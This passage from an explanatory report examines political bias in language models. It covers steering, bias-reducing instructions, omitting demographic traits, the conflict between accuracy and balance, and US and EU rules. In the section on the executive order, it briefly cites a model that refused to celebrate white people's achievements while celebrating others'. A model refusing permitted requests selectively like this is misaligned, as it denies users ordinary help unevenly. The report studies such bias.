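Instead, it made the predictions for every group more Democratic. Of the 367 predictions that changed, 315 moved towards the Democrats. The error in the overall vote share rose from 1.4 to 6.6 percentage points, and the largest error for men or women rose from 5.2 to 10.1 points. The largest error for any racial group didn't improve. The direction probably carried information about party as well as race, since the two are closely related in American elections.

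These experiments used one small model and fairly simple methods, so steering may work better in future. For now, steering is more useful for studying bias than for removing it. It also requires access to the model's internals, which businesses that use a closed model don't have.

### Giving the model instructions

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but they can make a model less helpful. Phan and colleagues tested the system prompt that Anthropic uses to make Claude even-handed. With the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two scores hardly changed. Some of that loss depends on how helpfulness is defined, because the grader took marks off for hedging, and a user who wanted a balanced answer might welcome the extra caveats.

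Other instructions target stereotypes. Jeoung and colleagues tried three on the models they had found to give exaggerated portrayals of Democrats and Republicans. One explained that people tend to overestimate how common a group's distinctive traits are. Another asked the model to give reasons. The third showed the model its first answer and the explanation about overestimating, then asked it to revise.

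They measured the results with a number called κ (kappa). It takes the answer that the model treats as most distinctive of a party, and divides its representativeness in the model's estimates by the real share of the party that gives it. If a model makes an answer ten times as common among Republicans as among Democrats, and 20% of Republicans really give it, κ is 10 / 0.2, or 50. These are the averages for the election survey:

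| Model | No added instruction | Explanation | Reasons | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 115 | 27 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83 | 22 | 22 | 43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69 | 22 | 19 | 41 |
| Gemini Pro | 45 | 27 | 23 | 14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 17 | 9 | 12 |

The explanation reduced κ for five of the six models and raised it for Llama 3 8B. The real survey answers give a κ of about 18, so a perfectly accurate model would score the same, although the researchers treat a lower κ as better. The explanation brought the first four models much closer to 18. Qwen and Llama 3 8B started below 18, so a further reduction could mean that they were understating the differences between the parties, and the increase for Llama 3 8B may have been an improvement. The models are old and the results varied a lot between questions, but adding an explanation takes almost no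 effort.

Instructions meant to reduce bias can also increase it. Qi and colleagues told their models to consider each voter's individual circumstances without underweighting the political preferences of people of the same race or ethnicity. For the 2020 election, Claude portrayed Native American voters as 12.4 points too Democratic without the instruction and 25.8 points too Democratic with it. In the 2012 data, the instruction raised Claude's largest error for any racial group from 5.1 to 14.0 points.

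The instruction's wording probably explains this, because it assumes that members of a racial group share a political preference, which encourages the model to rely on the stereotype. Llama's largest racial error didn't increase, so the same instruction can affect two models differently. Claude's overall accuracy for 2020 rose from 84.7% to 85.0%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have thought the instruction was harmless.

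### Leaving out personal traits

If a model relies too heavily on someone's gender or race, it seems sensible not to mention it. Qi and colleagues tested this by leaving one trait at a time out of the 2020 voters' profiles. The table gives the errors in percentage points:

| Trait left out | Error measured | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Largest error for a gender | 10.7 → 6.2 (−42%) | 4.9 → 3.8 (−22%) |
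| Education | Largest error for an education level | 10.9 → 3.9 (−64%) | 6.3 → 7.2 (not significant) |
| Race | Average error across racial groups | 4.3 → 6.1 (+42%) | 4.9 → 6.9 (+41%) |

Leaving out gender helped because the models had given it far too much weight. Without it, the gap between men and women in Claude's answers fell from almost 20 points to about 7, much closer to the real gap. Some of the gap remained because men and women also differ in traits that were still included, such as ideology.

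Race was different because Claude had been fairly accurate about it, and the other details in the profile couldn't make up for its absence. When race was removed, Claude's estimate for Black voters went from almost exactly right to 18.5 points too Republican. Many Black Americans vote Democratic even when their age, education and ideology would lead a model to expect otherwise.

Leaving out a trait therefore helps when the model's exaggeration does more harm than the loss of information. A developer needs data on how the groups really behave to know which harm is larger. They can't tell from accuracy, since none of these changes moved it by more than 1.2 points.

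The right choice also depends on the task. A pollster wants the results to show real differences between groups, while an employer ranking job applicants should usually want race to make no difference. Deleting the word "Black" from an application may not be enough to ensure this, because a model can infer race from a name or dialect.

### When the evidence favours one side

Equal treatment and accuracy usually go together, but they conflict when one side's claim is much better supported. Suppose one user asks a chatbot to argue that a tax cut will pay for itself, and another asks it to argue that the same tax cut will increase the deficit. Most academic economists reject the first claim. A developer could choose between two policies:

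| Request | Equal treatment | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Argue that the tax cut will pay for itself | A persuasive paragraph with no caveat | A paragraph about investment and growth, with a note that most economists expect these to recover only part of the cost |
| Argue that the tax cut will increase the deficit | A persuasive paragraph with no caveat | A persuasive paragraph with no caveat |

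A paired-prompt test could mark the accuracy-first answers as biased because only one has a caveat. A grader could use Phan and colleagues' list of techniques to justify or reject that result, because it includes both applying more scepticism to one side and "false balance", which means presenting a fringe view and a consensus view as equally valid. The grader has to decide how settled the question is before applying the list.

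The best case for equal treatment is that the user asked for an argument and can ask separately whether the claim is true. They may be preparing for a debate or trying to understand their opponents. Developers and experts also make mistakes about what is settled. If a model leans left, it will probably err by adding more caveats to right-wing claims than to left-wing ones. Across millions of conversations, those caveats could give one side a large advantage, even if each one seems reasonable.

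The best case for accuracy is that many readers can't tell a weak argument from a strong one when both are well written. The person who asked for the paragraph may know that it is one-sided, but people who see it on social media won't. A chatbot that writes equally polished arguments for a weak claim and a strong one misleads readers into thinking the two are equally well supported.

One way to reduce the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment is to have the chatbot respond according to the type of request. If someone asks whether a tax cut will pay for itself, people on both sides should get the same accurate answer. If they ask whether the government should cut taxes anyway, the question is partly about values, and treating both sides equally makes more sense. For a persuasive essay, the chatbot could write the best honest case without inventing evidence and add one sentence about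 what most experts think.

Auditors could also match requests by the strength of the evidence. For example, they could pair the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves with the claim that rent control increases the supply of housing. The second claim appeals more to the left, and most economists doubt both. A fair chatbot should add a similar caveat to each. Someone would still have to judge which claims are equally weak, but that judgement would be public and open to challenge.

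Training towards a midpoint is riskier. Phan and colleagues argue that their method leaves points of consensus alone and changes only what the left and right dispute, but partisans also dispute facts. If one reference answer is accurate and the other isn't, an answer halfway between them will be partly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus position.

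### Neutrality rules for AI that the US government buys

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an order that sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful, prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

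The second principle bars developers only from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them. A company can therefore meet part of the requirement by publishing its system prompt. The rule applies more clearly to the deliberate changes to Grok's instructions than to a lean that a model picked up from its training text, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a slant was intentional.

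The White House guidance of December 2025 explains how agencies should apply the order. The agency buying a model judges whether the model complies, mainly from the seller's documents. These must include a description of the model and a way for users to report biased answers. The agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts. If a seller refuses to fix a problem, the agency can end the contract, and the order makes the seller pay for removing the model. The guidance doesn't cover national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) told its buyers to put both principles in new contracts.

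The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, wrote several drafts of its own contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the March version required "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. The stricter June version required contractors to "ensure" compliance and let the government run unannounced tests without revealing its methods in advance.

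The final clause is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to build models that answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and they have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The government can still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. It can charge a contractor up to 25% of the value of the affected order for removing a model.

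The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause doesn't cancel the president's order or the White House guidance, so agencies still have to apply the original principles.

The order's supporters argue that the government shouldn't pay for products that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's Founding Fathers in images, and another that refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of people of other races. The order applies only to federal purchases, so it doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers.

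One objection is that the order takes a political side while demanding neutrality. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI, although researchers study both with data. A company that wants a federal contract might make its model avoid accurate findings about discrimination in case an official considers them ideological. If the company sells the same model to everyone, the model would avoid those findings when answering the public too. The December guidance does not mention DEI when it states the neutrality principle, which makes the wording more even-handed but also vaguer.

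Companies also had practical objections. Critics of the June draft included Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Pullin and colleagues point out that a contractor may have to answer for a model made by another company, which may not know that the government is using it. Secret tests make it harder for companies to prepare, but also harder to train a model just to pass. The final clause relieved some critics, but they still worry about how it will work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

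### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates harmful uses and risks of AI, but the EU doesn't require chatbots to be politically neutral. The Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A slight political lean in ordinary answers would probably not fall under this ban.

The Act also treats systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote. Their developers will have to check training data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm fundamental rights, but this requirement doesn't apply yet. A general chatbot may fall outside this category even if people ask it whom to vote for, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models also have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, which can include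 damage to democratic processes.

Companies make the first assessment themselves. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most other systems. The main advantage of this approach over the American one is that no government has to define political neutrality. The drawback is that a chatbot could favour one party slightly but consistently without breaking these rules.
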